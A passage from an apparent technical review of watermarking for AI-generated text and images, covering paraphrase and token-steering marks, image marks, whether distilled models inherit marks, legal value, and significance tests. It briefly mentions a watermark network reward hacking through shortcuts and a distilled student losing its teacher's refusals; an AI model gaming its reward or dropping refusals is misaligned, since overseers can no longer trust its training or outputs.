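On news text of 128 tokens, the system embedded about 5.6 bits and decoded 95.63% of them correctly. Running the paraphraser five times and keeping the best version raised this above 99%. Accuracy stayed near 95% or 96% on four collections of chatbot answers but fell to 91.4% on a mixed collection with much structured text, such as XML. The system embeds about one bit per 23 tokens, less than half the density of REMARK-LLM at eight bits. When Xu, Jia and colleagues raised the similarity weight to 5, the paraphrases stayed closer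 to the originals but bit accuracy fell to 76%.

The 2025 survey by Xu and colleagues attributes the method's strength to the larger range of changes that paraphrasing allows, compared with swapping synonyms. That range also makes the signal harder to identify. Nobody specified how a 0-sentence should differ from a 1-sentence, and Xu, Jia and colleagues could see no clear difference in their own examples. They gave a GPT model ten labelled sentences of each type and asked it to sort 2,000 new ones. It got 57% right, which they call close to guessing. On that many sentences, 57% is well above chance, so some trace of the signal is detectable from very few examples. But an owner could tell a court little about why a particular sentence counts as a 1.

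Watermarking text by rewriting it doesn't require a learned decoder. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) evaluates a simpler approach, in which a language model paraphrases the finished text while applying a keyed watermark. This needs no watermark training, and a formula can check for the mark. The approach works on open-ended prose but struggles with code, where the rewrite also has to run correctly. Xu, Jia and colleagues tried a version with their small paraphrasers and recovered only 63.81% of the bits. A larger paraphraser might do better, since it has more good phrasings to choose from.

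### Steering each token

A keyed watermark raises a language model's scores for the favoured tokens before the model converts those scores into probabilities. Wong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking*, replaced both the key and the counting formula with small trained networks and left the language model unchanged.

At each step, their encoder takes the preceding ten tokens and the 20 highest-scoring candidates. It gives each candidate a value $w_i$ that is almost always close to 1 or −1, and the remaining tokens get 0. The new score is

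$$\hat{l}_i = l_i + \delta w_i$$

where $l_i$ is the language model's own score and $\delta$ is the strength, which they set at 1.25. Adding 1.25 to a score multiplies that token's weight by about 3.5, and subtracting it divides by the same amount. Take the bridge "over", "across" or "above" the river, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the encoder favours "across" and disfavours the other two, the probabilities become about 0.14, 0.84 and 0.02. That is a strong push, but only towards a word that the language model already considered likely.

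The decoder is another small network that returns only a yes or no, not a signature, so two companies using the same trained pair would have the same mark. Wong and colleagues suggest adding a second pattern of 1s and −1s, derived from a secret key, and training a little longer, which brings back part of the method that the networks replaced. Keyed watermarks can now carry many bits. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), the program gives each bit of the message its own scoring of the vocabulary, flips that scoring if the bit is 0, and chooses every token using all the scorings together. The detector averages the scores for each bit over the text, and a statistical test shows how likely that average would be in unmarked text.

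Training the token-score model requires running a language model inside the training loop. Wong and colleagues used the small model OPT-1.3B, with its parameters frozen. They also used it to simulate paraphrasing and to compare the meaning of marked and unmarked text, which would normally take two more models. Different models usually split text into different tokens, and converting between them breaks the calculation of gradients. To simulate paraphrasing, they prompted OPT to rewrite the marked passage before passing it to the decoder. To compare meaning, they prompted it to sum up a passage in one word and compared its internal vectors for the marked and unmarked versions.

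They also trained in stages, as Souček and colleagues did for images. They trained only for detection in the first 10,000 steps, added the meaning loss for the next 10,000, and added simulated paraphrasing last. The run took about five days on one graphics processor.

A converter lets the trained pair work with other language models. It turns the other model's tokens into plain text and splits that text into OPT's tokens, both when adding the watermark and when reading it. Sometimes a candidate token splits in two or merges with the word before it, so the encoder scores the wrong token. Across four models, the two tokenizations agreed about 73% of the time on average. Assuming that mismatches are independent, Wong and colleagues calculate that more than half of the 20 candidates will be misaligned only 0.7% of the time. The conversion also raised the time to generate 200 tokens on Llama2-7B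 from 5.2 to 8.4 seconds.

The results below are for Llama2-7B, which was not used in training. The three middle columns give F1 scores after replacing half the words with synonyms, inserting the marked text into three times as much human writing, or paraphrasing it. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model. Lower is better, and unmarked text scored 6.81.

| Method | Unedited | Synonyms | Buried | Paraphrased | Perplexity |
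|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard keyed watermark | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.846 | 0.858 | 8.66 |
| DiPmark, a keyed method designed to preserve word probabilities | 0.983 | 0.779 | 0.915 | 0.670 | 7.68 |
| End-to-end model | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.978 | 0.916 | 7.73 |

The learned model thus combines roughly the fluency of the gentler keyed method with better resistance to edits than either keyed method. Simulated paraphrasing accounts for a good part of this resistance. Without it, the F1 score on paraphrased text fell to 0.867. The mark still reduces performance on demanding tasks. A code-writing model solved 43% of its test problems unmarked, 34% with the learned mark, 36% with DiPmark and 22% with the standard keyed watermark. The F1 scores are also slightly optimistic for every method, because Wong and colleagues picked the threshold that gave each its best score. At that threshold, the learned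 decoder wrongly flagged about 1% of unmarked texts on average and 3% in the Llama2-7B test. A 1% error rate might be acceptable for a platform that labels machine-made text, but it is high for an accusation of theft.

This system is easier to inspect than a paraphraser, because an owner can run the encoder again on a finished text to see which tokens it favoured. In one pair of samples, the marked text had 83 favoured tokens and 42 disfavoured ones, and the unmarked text had 53 and 69. Counting these tokens works almost as well as using the decoder. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, counting caught 95% of unedited marked texts and 65% of paraphrased ones, against 99% and 75% for the decoder. A person can therefore check most of what the decoder detects. But the favoured share of the vocabulary changes with context, whereas in a keyed watermark the designer fixes it in advance.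 In five collections of ordinary text, the share averaged about 40%, with a typical spread of 11 to 13 percentage points. Without a fixed baseline, the usual formula can't be used to calculate how surprising a given count is.

*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose the favoured tokens, again with the language model frozen. The rewards cover detection on clean and attacked text. The paper adds penalties to prevent reward hacking, where the network could find a shortcut that scores well without improving the watermark. The repeated words and swapped pronouns that Yoo and colleagues found in the Adversarial Watermarking Transformer look like an earlier example of such a shortcut.

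Steering has an advantage over rewriting because every marked word comes from the language model's own shortlist. Wong and colleagues argue that a rewriter trained on question-and-answer text will damage code, which it has never seen. This seems right, given the nonsense that REMARK-LLM produced in a mathematical abstract. But only whoever runs the language model can add the mark by steering, whereas a rewriter can mark any text, including text written by a person.

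### Patterns in pixels

According to the survey *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* (Wang, Byrnes and colleagues, 2021), the first papers on hiding data with neural networks appeared in 2017. One early system was impractical because it needed the original picture to read the mark. HiDDeN (Zhu and colleagues, 2018) was the first system trained end to end, and most later designs follow it. *CASIAL* (2026) describes the usual layout as an encoder, a noise layer and a decoder.

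The noise layer, or distortion layer, applies the simulated edits during training. The decoder's errors pass back through it to the encoder, so every edit needs usable slopes, and for JPEG compression HiDDeN relied on smooth imitations. Souček and colleagues, in their Pixel Seal system, apply the real edit $T$ to the marked picture $x_w$ and compute

$$\tilde{x}_w = x_w + \text{nograd}\left(T(x_w) - x_w\right)$$

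where "nograd" tells the program to ignore the bracketed part when it calculates slopes. The decoder gets the truly compressed picture, but the corrections return to the encoder as though no compression had happened. It is the same trick as the straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax for words. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) argues that this need for slopes, more than any property of the network, decides which kinds of damage can enter training. The straight-through trick loosens that limit, though its slopes carry no information about what the edit did.

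Pixel Seal hides 256 bits in a picture, compared with eight bits in a paragraph for REMARK-LLM. Pixel Seal's encoder computes the mark on a copy shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and the program enlarges the mark to full size before adding it to the picture. A fixed formula weakens the mark in smooth areas such as sky, where people would notice it, and leaves it stronger along edges. On 1,000 AI-generated pictures, Souček and colleagues report a bit accuracy of 100% without edits, 98% after compression and 95% after geometric edits such as cropping. Accuracy was 91%, or about 23 wrong bits out of 256, after a crop to half the area combined with strong compression and a brightness change. MBRS, an older system with the same payload, was also perfect without edits but fell to 50% under the combined edit. The mark is harder to recover from video, and Pixel Seal's accuracy fell to about 70% when the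 combined edit included video compression.

*Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) reports that moderate JPEG compression, resizing and a two-degree rotation each left less than 0.1% of the watermark's bits wrong. Cropping and then resizing left 7.7% wrong, because the crop removes part of the mark along with the border. Training used no distortions for the first 2,000 steps, then phased in six types over the next 10,000.

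All these figures describe edits that the designers had in mind. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Shallow Watermarking*, tested changes that training had not covered. They split the pixels into two sets and trained versions of HiDDeN with random noise on only one. As they made the decoder deeper, it made fewer errors with noise on the trained set and more with noise on the other. They attribute this to deep networks magnifying small input changes from layer to layer, which training suppresses only for the changes it includes. If they are right, a deeper decoder may do better in the designers' tests but fail more often outside them.

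Li and colleagues later used an untrained decoder, a shallow network with random parameters generated from a seed number. They adjust each picture directly until this network returns the desired 36 bits. The decoder made no errors on unedited pictures, while HiDDeN, retrained for 36 bits, had an error rate of 19.31%. The seed serves as a secret key, but the network it generates is no easier to interpret than a trained one.

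Google's image watermark also uses a trained encoder and decoder. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a scheme that marks pictures after they are generated, and treats robustness, picture quality and payload (the number of bits the mark carries) as a three-way trade-off. It separates detecting the mark from reading its bits. Detection is enough to label a picture as machine-made, but a claim of ownership may also need the bits, because they can record which model or customer the picture came from.

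## From a marked output to a claim on a model

An owner who finds their watermark in a text can claim that the text came from their model or, if another model wrote it, that the other model was made from theirs. A match is direct evidence only for the first claim. The second needs several further steps, which designers of learned text watermarks mostly did not take.

In *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer*, Abdelnabi and Fritz distinguish their work from model watermarking, which they describe as mainly meant to prove ownership and protect against theft. They aim instead to trace text and prevent misuse. In their scenario, a company sells access to a language model, a customer uses it to mass-produce fake news, and news platforms that hold a copy of the decoder recognise the articles. If the company gives each customer a different signature, it can also identify the customer responsible.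 They plan for an opponent who wants to escape tracing, not one who disputes who owns a model.

In REMARK-LLM, Zhang and colleagues discuss claiming ownership of generated text, not of a model. One of their examples is a publisher who earns money from a chatbot's writing without acknowledging it. The attacks they plan for do not include training a new model on the text.

Now suppose that an owner marks its chatbot's answers and suspects a competitor of distilling the chatbot. The owner's argument would have four premises:

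1. The answers that the competitor collected carried the mark.
2. A model trained on marked answers reproduces the mark.
3. The mark outlasts any further training the competitor did.
4. No innocent route explains the mark in the competitor's model.

*Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to protect models, includes the core of this argument in its description of the problem. It states that a pirated model keeps an identifier similar to the original's and that an independently trained model does not. For marks in outputs, both claims need testing. If the mark never reached the competitor, did not transfer, or was later lost, the owner finds nothing and a guilty competitor goes undetected. If the mark has an innocent source, the owner accuses the wrong company.

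### The collected answers carried the mark

In both the Adversarial Watermarking Transformer and REMARK-LLM, the encoder is a separate network that runs after the language model. Someone who steals the language model's parameters and runs them without the encoder gets unmarked text, so these marks would not help with a leak like Mistral's. Openly published models have the same problem, because users can leave out the watermarking step. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore tried to train a mark into the parameters, so that the model would produce it on its own.

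A distiller, in contrast, does collect marked answers, because the company running the service adds the mark before sending them. But the mark may be weakest in the answers a distiller wants most. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a keyed watermark from Meta and shows that its signal grows with the model's uncertainty about the next token. Where one token is almost certain, as in much of a calculation or a computer program, there are almost no alternatives for the watermark to favour. The paper adds that reinforcement learning has already made modern reasoning models unusually certain of their words.

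A distiller can also dilute the mark by mixing marked answers with other text. How much dilution a mark can withstand depends on how models learn it.

### A model trained on marked answers reproduces the mark

The best evidence for a learned mark comes from images. *Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to protect networks that turn one picture into another, for example by removing rain from a photograph or ribs from a chest X-ray. Someone can copy such a network by sending in many pictures, collecting the results, and training a second network (a surrogate) on the pairs. To defend against this, an encoder placed after the original network hides the same mark in every output. The mark can be a whole picture, such as a company logo, instead of a string of bits, and the decoder returns that picture.

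Their argument that a surrogate has to learn such a mark is short. Write $M(a)$ for the original network's output on a picture $a$, and $\delta$ for the mark. The copier's training pairs then have the form

$$(a,\; M(a) + \delta)$$

The surrogate's training targets are $M(a) + \delta$, so a surrogate that computes only $M(a)$ is always off by $\delta$. Training to reduce this error pushes the surrogate towards adding the mark, whatever architecture the copier chose.

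The push to reproduce the mark may be weak, though, because an invisible mark is small and squaring makes small errors add very little to the loss. Suppose a surrogate is off by 10 brightness levels at a typical pixel, and the mark changes that pixel by 2 levels. The ordinary error adds 100 to the loss and leaving out the mark adds 4, so training can lower the loss more by reducing the ordinary error. The formula also represents the mark as one fixed pattern, but a learned encoder can hide the same logo differently in each picture, and the surrogate then has to imitate the encoder as well.

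At first, the decoder could not read the mark in surrogates' outputs at all, because it had only seen clean marked pictures and the surrogates added noise. Zhang and colleagues trained one simple surrogate and then trained the decoder further on its outputs. The decoder could then read the mark in surrogates with other architectures and loss functions. *High-frequency Matters* (2023), a paper about attacks on such marks, repeated the method and retrieved the mark from surrogate outputs in 100% of cases, again after training the decoder further. However, it deliberately trained the surrogates until they overfitted the hidden signal, which favours the owner.

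A logo found after the extra training is acceptable evidence only if the owner finished that training before examining the accused model. An owner who adjusted the decoder on the accused model's outputs could teach it to find the logo there.

For text, the experiments on inheritance use marks that people designed. He, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, listed common adjectives and looked up rare synonyms for each in a dictionary database. For each adjective, a secret function determines whether the service always keeps the original word or always replaces it with a particular synonym, such as "outstanding" for "great". These replacements can produce errors, such as "a outstanding deal of individual variability" in one of their sample summaries. A second version chooses between British and American spellings.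 Neither version uses a trained encoder or decoder, so neither is a learned watermark.

Imitation models trained on the marked outputs of a translation service, a summariser and an image captioner picked up the marked word choices. Each marked word had two synonyms, so a model not trained on these outputs should use the secretly chosen word about a third of the time. The imitators used it 92% of the time in translations, 91% in summaries and 100% in captions. Translation quality fell by only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. When the copier used material different from the service's own training text, the rates were still 89% for spoken-language sentences and 90% for legal text. The mark remained detectable when only 10% of the imitator's training translations came from the marked service.

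For comparison, they tested a method from 2011 that converts each word, or each run of words, into a bit and favours outputs with more 1s. Imitators of the translation service learned the pattern when the bits came from single words or pairs, with rates of about 65% against 50% by chance. Patterns based on runs of three words or whole sentences were too hard to learn, and the rate of 54% could not be distinguished from chance.

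Gu and colleagues found the same for modern keyed watermarks. They trained a student model on 640,000 marked passages generated by a teacher model. In the method they tested most closely, the key and some number of preceding tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary the teacher favours. The table gives the median probability that unmarked text would score at least as high as a 200-token passage, so smaller numbers mean a clearer mark.

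| Preceding tokens that determine the favoured words | Teacher's text | Student's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| One | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |

The mark was about equally easy to detect in the teacher's text in all three cases, so an owner cannot tell from their own outputs whether a student will inherit it. A student has only one list of favoured words to learn when the list doesn't depend on preceding tokens, whereas with two preceding tokens it must see each pair often enough to learn a separate, unrelated list. Halving the strength of the push toward favoured words also made the mark harder to learn. More training helped in a related experiment, which suggests that students learn weak marks slowly rather than not at all. The results held when the student was a smaller model with a different tokenizer.

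In another of their experiments, half the passages carried one key and half another, and the student learned both, but much less well. For the version with one preceding token, the median probability rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to between 0.01 and 0.03. Giving each customer a separate signature, so that texts can be traced to customers, therefore makes it harder to trace models trained on those texts. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaigns against Claude. If each account had received its own signature, a student trained on all the answers together might have learned none of the signatures.

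Gu and colleagues looked for the mark in ordinary generated text, but a faint trace may need a more sensitive test. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) developed such tests in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, for a keyed watermark that depends on the two preceding tokens. They had a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the teacher, generate about 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They then fine-tuned a student model of the same size on mixtures with 0% to 100% of the pairs marked. Marked data barely affected the student's average performance on standard benchmarks, so a copier would have had little warning that the data was marked.

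The student leans towards the teacher's favoured words only after token pairs that appeared in its marked training text. Most pairs in freely generated text did not appear there, so they add noise. The testers therefore need to recreate the contexts in which the teacher produced marked words. If they have the student's parameters, they can feed it the teacher's marked text and check at each position whether its predictions lean towards the favoured words. If they can only query the student, they prompt it with similar questions and count only the token pairs that occur often in marked text. In both cases they score up to millions of tokens and count each combination once, because repeats would not be independent evidence.

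Access to the student's parameters made the test more powerful by orders of magnitude. With that access, the mark was detectable when only 5% of the student's training data carried it, with a false-alarm probability below 10⁻⁵. A competitor that only sells answers over the internet keeps its parameters private, so the owner has to rely on the weaker test that doesn't use them.

The *TextSeal* paper contains a test closer to commercial distillation, because a student with 3 billion parameters learns long chains of reasoning from a teacher with 14 billion. Sander and colleagues chose 5,000 mathematics problems that the student could not solve, had the teacher write solutions, and kept those that were correct, complete and free of long repetitions. The teacher wrote one set without a watermark and one with each of three methods: TextSeal, SynthID (the keyed text watermark that Google uses in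 Gemini) and an older keyed method called Gumbel-max. In Gumbel-max, on which TextSeal builds, the key generates the random numbers that the model uses to draw each token, so its choices look random but agree with the key. After training the student on the solutions, they fed the solutions back to it and checked whether its top predictions agreed with the key.

| Mark in the teacher's solutions | Solutions kept | Student's score on school mathematics | Chance of the student's agreement with the key if it had inherited nothing |
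|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | not given |
| SynthID | 2,408 | 75.2% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8% | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |

The student scored 64.5% before training, so distillation worked and the marks did not hinder it. All three marks transferred. TextSeal led Gumbel-max because it had more usable solutions, and the lead disappeared when every student got the same amount of data. The exact figures call for some caution because the paper also gives a value of 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for what looks like the same TextSeal test. Either value would be decisive, but the gap between them shows how much such figures depend on the details of scoring.

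This test was about as favourable to the owner as possible. All the student's training solutions came from the marked teacher, and the testers had the student's parameters and knew exactly which solutions it was trained on. A real owner would probably have none of these advantages.

TextSeal, SynthID, Gumbel-max and the marks in the 2023 and 2024 studies are all keyed. Nobody seems to have shown that a model trained on text with a learned watermark inherits the mark. Abdelnabi and Fritz tested how editing the text affects their mark, but not how training on it does, and the same is true of REMARK-LLM.

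In the experiments with designed marks, a student readily learned a pattern that was the same everywhere but had trouble with one that changed unpredictably with the context. An owner can estimate how hard a designed mark will be to learn by looking at its rule, but a learned mark has no written rule. The Adversarial Watermarking Transformer mostly swaps small words such as prepositions, and a student could plausibly learn a slight preference for "across" over "over". But the decoder needs changes that together encode a signature, and it has not been trained on a student's writing. The image experiments suggest that it would at least need retraining.

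The signature in the paraphrasing system of Xu, Jia and colleagues may also be hard for a student to inherit. The system writes each sentence in a 0-style or a 1-style, following the signature. For the signature 1011, a student might learn to write mostly in the 1-style without learning that the second sentence should be a 0. The owner would then find more 1s than 0s but could not recover the signature. A student may be most likely to inherit the watermark from Wong, Zhou and colleagues' token-steering model. Its encoder is a small network that probably favours similar tokens in similar contexts, and a student could learn that pattern more easily than the thousands of unrelated lists that a key produces. Nobody appears to have tested this.

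### The mark outlasts further training

Gu and colleagues also further trained students that had learned a mark on ordinary web text, and the mark disappeared from their outputs. Weak learning probably does not explain the loss, because these students had learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every token, which contain more information than a distiller gets from ordinary answers.

A more sensitive test might still have found a trace. In the 2024 study, Sander and colleagues detected a mark even though 95% of the student's training data was unmarked. But that student learned from marked and unmarked text at the same time. A copier who trains on ordinary text afterwards works directly against the inherited mark, and can continue for as long as they like.

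He and colleagues left fine-tuning and pruning (deleting the less important parameters) to future work, and the TextSeal test ended with distillation. A competitor building a commercial model would normally train it further. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that developers should test defences against distillation after further reinforcement learning, because some that seem effective straight after distillation fail after this extra training. Whether an inherited watermark would also fail is unknown. Reinforcement learning typically rewards right answers rather than particular wording, so it might erode a watermark less than training on ordinary text does, but this is an untested guess.

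For an owner, this is the weakest of the four premises. A test that finds no watermark is also little evidence of a competitor's honesty, since a single extra round of training can produce that result.

### No innocent route explains the mark

One innocent explanation for a mark in a suspect model's output is coincidence. With a keyed watermark, a formula gives the chance that an unrelated model would agree with the key. Coincidence is harder to rule out with a learned mark. When Zhang and colleagues trained their image decoder only on marked pictures, it learned to return the logo for any picture, so they had to add unmarked pictures to the training and require a blank result for them. Because the decoder learned this distinction from examples, an owner has to check that it also returns a blank result for pictures from unrelated networks that do the same job as the protected one.

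The harder case is a developer who trained on marked text without meaning to copy anything. Suppose company A marks its chatbot's answers, and its customers paste them into forums, product reviews and help pages. Company B has never queried A's chatbot, but it trains a model on public web pages that include these answers. If the mark transfers, B's model will have it for the same reason a distilled model would.

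The test from Sander and colleagues correctly rejects the hypothesis that B's model did not train on A's outputs, but it cannot show how B got those outputs. A's mistake is to infer from this training that B's model was made from A's model.

A very small probability does not help A either, because it measures how sure the tester can be, not how much B took. In one set of tests in the 2024 study, A's text always made up 5% of the student's training data, but the share of A's recorded outputs that had been in that data varied. The typical probability was about 10⁻⁶ when that share was 0.1%, and below 10⁻³⁰ when it was 10%.

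The share of marked text might better distinguish the two cases. A distiller's training set could consist largely of A's answers, while a web collection would probably contain only a small share from any one chatbot. But the experiments used fine-tuning sets of about 14 million tokens, and it is unclear how the results carry over to web collections, which are many times larger. Making the test more sensitive would not solve the problem, because it would also flag more companies like B.

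B can also innocently end up with a larger share of A's output in its training data in other ways. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who use ChatGPT for tasks they are paid to do themselves. If B hires people to write example conversations and they secretly use A's chatbot, B's fine-tuning data will look much like a distiller's. Developers have also used other companies' chatbots to generate instruction data for newer models, and a third company might train on that data without knowing which chatbot wrote it.

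A's best reply is probably to use its own records. If A suspects certain accounts, it can save the answers it sent them and give the student two sets of marked text to read, one of those answers and one of similar answers that A never sent to anybody. A much stronger lean on the first set would suggest that B trained on those answers, which people are unlikely to have posted online in bulk. The fall from about 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻³⁰ in the 2024 study suggests that such a comparison could work. But A has to store the answers, the sensitive version of the test needs B's parameters, and a reseller could have kept the answers and sold them to B as an ordinary data set. The mark would then be one piece of evidence among several, and A's case would depend heavily on the account records.

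Inheritance also weakens the simpler claim that a text came from the owner's model, because a student that inherits the mark passes it on to its own texts. Gu and colleagues trained a student on marked answers from a chat model that refused every harmful request in their test. The student complied with 71% of those requests, and the median probability that an unmarked text would match the watermark as well as its harmful answers did was 0.002. Someone relying on the mark could therefore blame the original model for what the student wrote. Gu and colleagues conclude that watermarks should be used to detect machine-written text, not to attribute it to a specific model. A mark that students cannot inherit is better evidence of which model wrote a text, but it cannot show that a student was distilled from the owner's model.

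### What proof of copying is worth in law

Even if an owner proves that a competitor trained on its model's answers, the competitor may not have broken copyright law. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026), an essay by a lecturer at Monash University Malaysia on Anthropic's accusations, argues this on the ground that copyright protects works by human authors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US appeals court confirmed that an AI system cannot be an author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case. If nobody holds copyright in a chatbot's answers, training on them does not infringe copyright, at least under traditional doctrine.

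Karim also argues that distillation copies behaviour, not text. Copyright does not cover ideas, systems or methods of operation, and in *Lotus v. Borland* a US court applied that rule to the menus of a spreadsheet program. A student who takes notes at a professor's public lectures and later builds a condensed course has learned from the professor without stealing anything, and Karim thinks distillation is somewhere between that and appropriation.

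The argument is about answers that no human wrote, so it does not settle cases where a chatbot reproduces somebody's protected text, and it does not cover a thief who copies the parameter file or the owner's code. Sander and colleagues note that it is an open question whether a model fine-tuned on another model's outputs is a derivative work of that other model. If Karim is right about the outputs, it will be hard to argue that the fine-tuned model is one, because a derivative work needs a protected original.

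The same reasoning weakens the ownership claim that Zhang and colleagues want to support. Their decoder might show convincingly that a publisher's article came from a certain chatbot, but the chatbot's owner may have no exclusive right to the text and so nothing to enforce against the publisher.

Contract law may offer the owner more. Developers' terms of use often forbid distillation, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and a customer who accepts the terms can breach them whether or not anyone holds copyright in the answers. But the terms bind only those who accepted them, so they don't bind Company B, which found the text on public web pages. An owner suing for breach has to connect the competitor with the accounts that collected the answers, for which Anthropic uses IP addresses and request metadata. An inherited watermark could then help connect those answers to the finished model,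 but it would do little without the account evidence.

Evidence in a lawsuit also has to persuade people who are not engineers, which is partly why He et al. designed their synonym mark. They argue that once a judge knows which words to look for, anyone who can read can tell a marked translation from an unmarked one, whereas people need special software to interpret a count of hidden bits. Learned marks are the hardest to explain in court, because even their owners cannot point to the words that carry them.

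An owner does not always need a court to press a claim of copying. The Llama3-V team withdrew its model after admitting that it had borrowed from another model, and the dispute over Chinese distillation has so far been an exchange of public accusations and denials between governments and companies. A watermark test could support such a claim even if the copying broke no law, provided that outsiders could run the test. They would need the key and a formula to check a keyed mark, but for a learned one they would need the owner's decoder and some reason to trust its output.

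## What a matching signature proves

Part of the string a decoder returns will match the owner's signature even when the text has nothing to do with the owner. To support an accusation, the owner must show that an unmarked text would rarely match as closely. Learned watermarking schemes use a significance test for this. The test works even if nobody can explain how the decoder reads a text, but only under conditions that an owner can easily break.

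### Counting matches

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester tries to discredit. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) tests for a keyed watermark, and its null hypothesis is that the text came from a source with no knowledge of the secret rule. For a learned watermark, the equivalent is that the source has no connection to the signature. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The tester sets a threshold in advance, such as 1%, and declares a text marked if its p-value is below it. If the p-values are correct, at most 1% of unmarked texts will be wrongly declared marked.

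In *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer*, Abdelnabi and Fritz count the matching bits. They assume that each bit read from an unmarked text matches the signature with probability 1/2, independently of the others, like a series of coin tosses. If $k$ of $n$ bits match, the p-value is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \frac{1}{2^n}$$

where $X$ is the number of matches and $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose which $i$ bits match. They use thresholds of 5% and 1%.

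One 80-word passage carries four bits. An unmarked passage matches all four by chance 1 time in 16, or 6.25%, so a single passage can never pass a 5% test, however well the decoder reads it. Two passages give eight bits, and the probability of at least seven matching by chance is 3.5%, which passes the test. Five passages give 20 bits. Of the 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 bits, one matches the signature completely and 20 differ from it in one place, so the probability of at least 19 matches is 21 in 1,048,576, or about 0.00002. The probability of at least 17 matches is about 0.0013.

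A stricter threshold also misses more marked texts. The table shows this trade-off for 20 bits at the system's two best-known bit accuracies, 97.04% and 86.3% (its least detectable setting), assuming that bit errors are independent.

| Matches required out of 20 | Unmarked texts that pass | Marked texts found at 97.04% accuracy | Marked texts found at 86.3% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.1% | over 99% | 95% |
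| 16 | 0.59% | over 99% | 87% |
| 17 | 0.13% | over 99% | 71% |
| 19 | 0.002% | 88% | 22% |

A p-value is not the probability that an accused party is innocent, which also depends on how many of the checked texts carry the mark. Suppose an owner checks 10,000 texts, ten of which carry the mark. With a threshold of 17 matches, the owner will flag all ten but also about 13 unmarked texts, so most of the accusations will be false. With a threshold of 19, the owner will probably flag nine of the ten and no unmarked texts.

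Researchers often report a z-score instead, which is the number of standard deviations by which the matches exceed the $n/2$ expected by chance:

$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

Seventeen matches out of 20 give a z-score of 3.13, and 19 give 4.02. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the same formula when the rule favours half the vocabulary, and they require a z-score above 4, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00003. This p-value comes from the normal (bell-shaped) curve, which only approximates the binomial distribution. For 17 matches out of 20, the curve gives 0.0009 instead of 0.0013.

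### Why the decoder can be a black box

The coin-toss assumption looks doubtful for a trained decoder, because nothing in its training makes the bits it reads from unmarked material independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. *The Stable Signature* (2023) describes an image watermark with a trained decoder. When the decoder read unmarked pictures, some bits were heavily biased towards 0 or 1, and some tended to change together.

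The formula still holds exactly if the randomness comes from the signature. Let $d$ be the string that the decoder returns for some unmarked text. Suppose the owner drew the signature by tossing a fair coin for each bit, without reference to the text or the decoder. Then, whatever $d$ is, each bit of the signature matches the corresponding bit of $d$ with probability 1/2, and the matches are independent because the coin tosses are. The number of matches therefore has exactly the binomial distribution in the formula.

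In the extreme case of a useless decoder that returns 1 for every bit of every text, the number of matches is the number of 1s in the signature. A signature made by 20 coin tosses contains 17 or more 1s with probability 0.0013, which agrees with the formula. *VideoMarkBench* (2025), a set of robustness tests for video watermarks, uses this argument to set its thresholds.

The argument doesn't depend on how the decoder works or what it has learned, so learned watermarks can have a guarantee against false positives, contrary to the complaint that they have none. But the argument requires a random signature to compare with the decoder's output. The token-steering model of Wong, Zhou and colleagues returns only a yes or no, and the image system that hides a company logo returns the logo. Neither has a random signature, so their false positive rates can only be estimated from examples.

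### A signature that suits the decoder

The guaranteed false positive rate is an average over all the signatures the owner might have drawn, but the owner draws one and uses it on every text. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheme in which 90% of keys never flag an unmarked text and the other 10% flag one in ten of them. The average false positive rate is 1%, as guaranteed, but an owner who draws a bad key has a rate of 10%.

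Such signatures exist because decoders are biased. Suppose that on unmarked text each of a decoder's 20 bits takes its more common value 60% of the time, independently of the others. A signature made up of these more common values will match at least 17 bits in 1.6% of unmarked texts, about 12 times the advertised rate, and at least 19 bits in 0.05%, about 26 times the advertised rate. Signatures that go against the bias match less often than advertised, so the average rate over all possible signatures equals the advertised one.

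Dao and colleagues measured the effect on two learned image watermarks, Stable Signature and VideoSeal, whose trained decoders read bits from a picture. They drew 1,000 random signatures for each and tested them on up to 10,000 unmarked pictures from each of several data sets, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%. They called a signature bad if its actual rate exceeded 1.5%. The table gives the worst result across the data sets, except in the last row, which is about marked pictures.

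| | Stable Signature | VideoSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Average false positive rate over all signatures | 0.70% | 0.73% |
| Bad signatures, using the binomial formula | 11.9% | 4.3% |
| Bad signatures, after calibrating on photographs | 26.4% | 11.7% |
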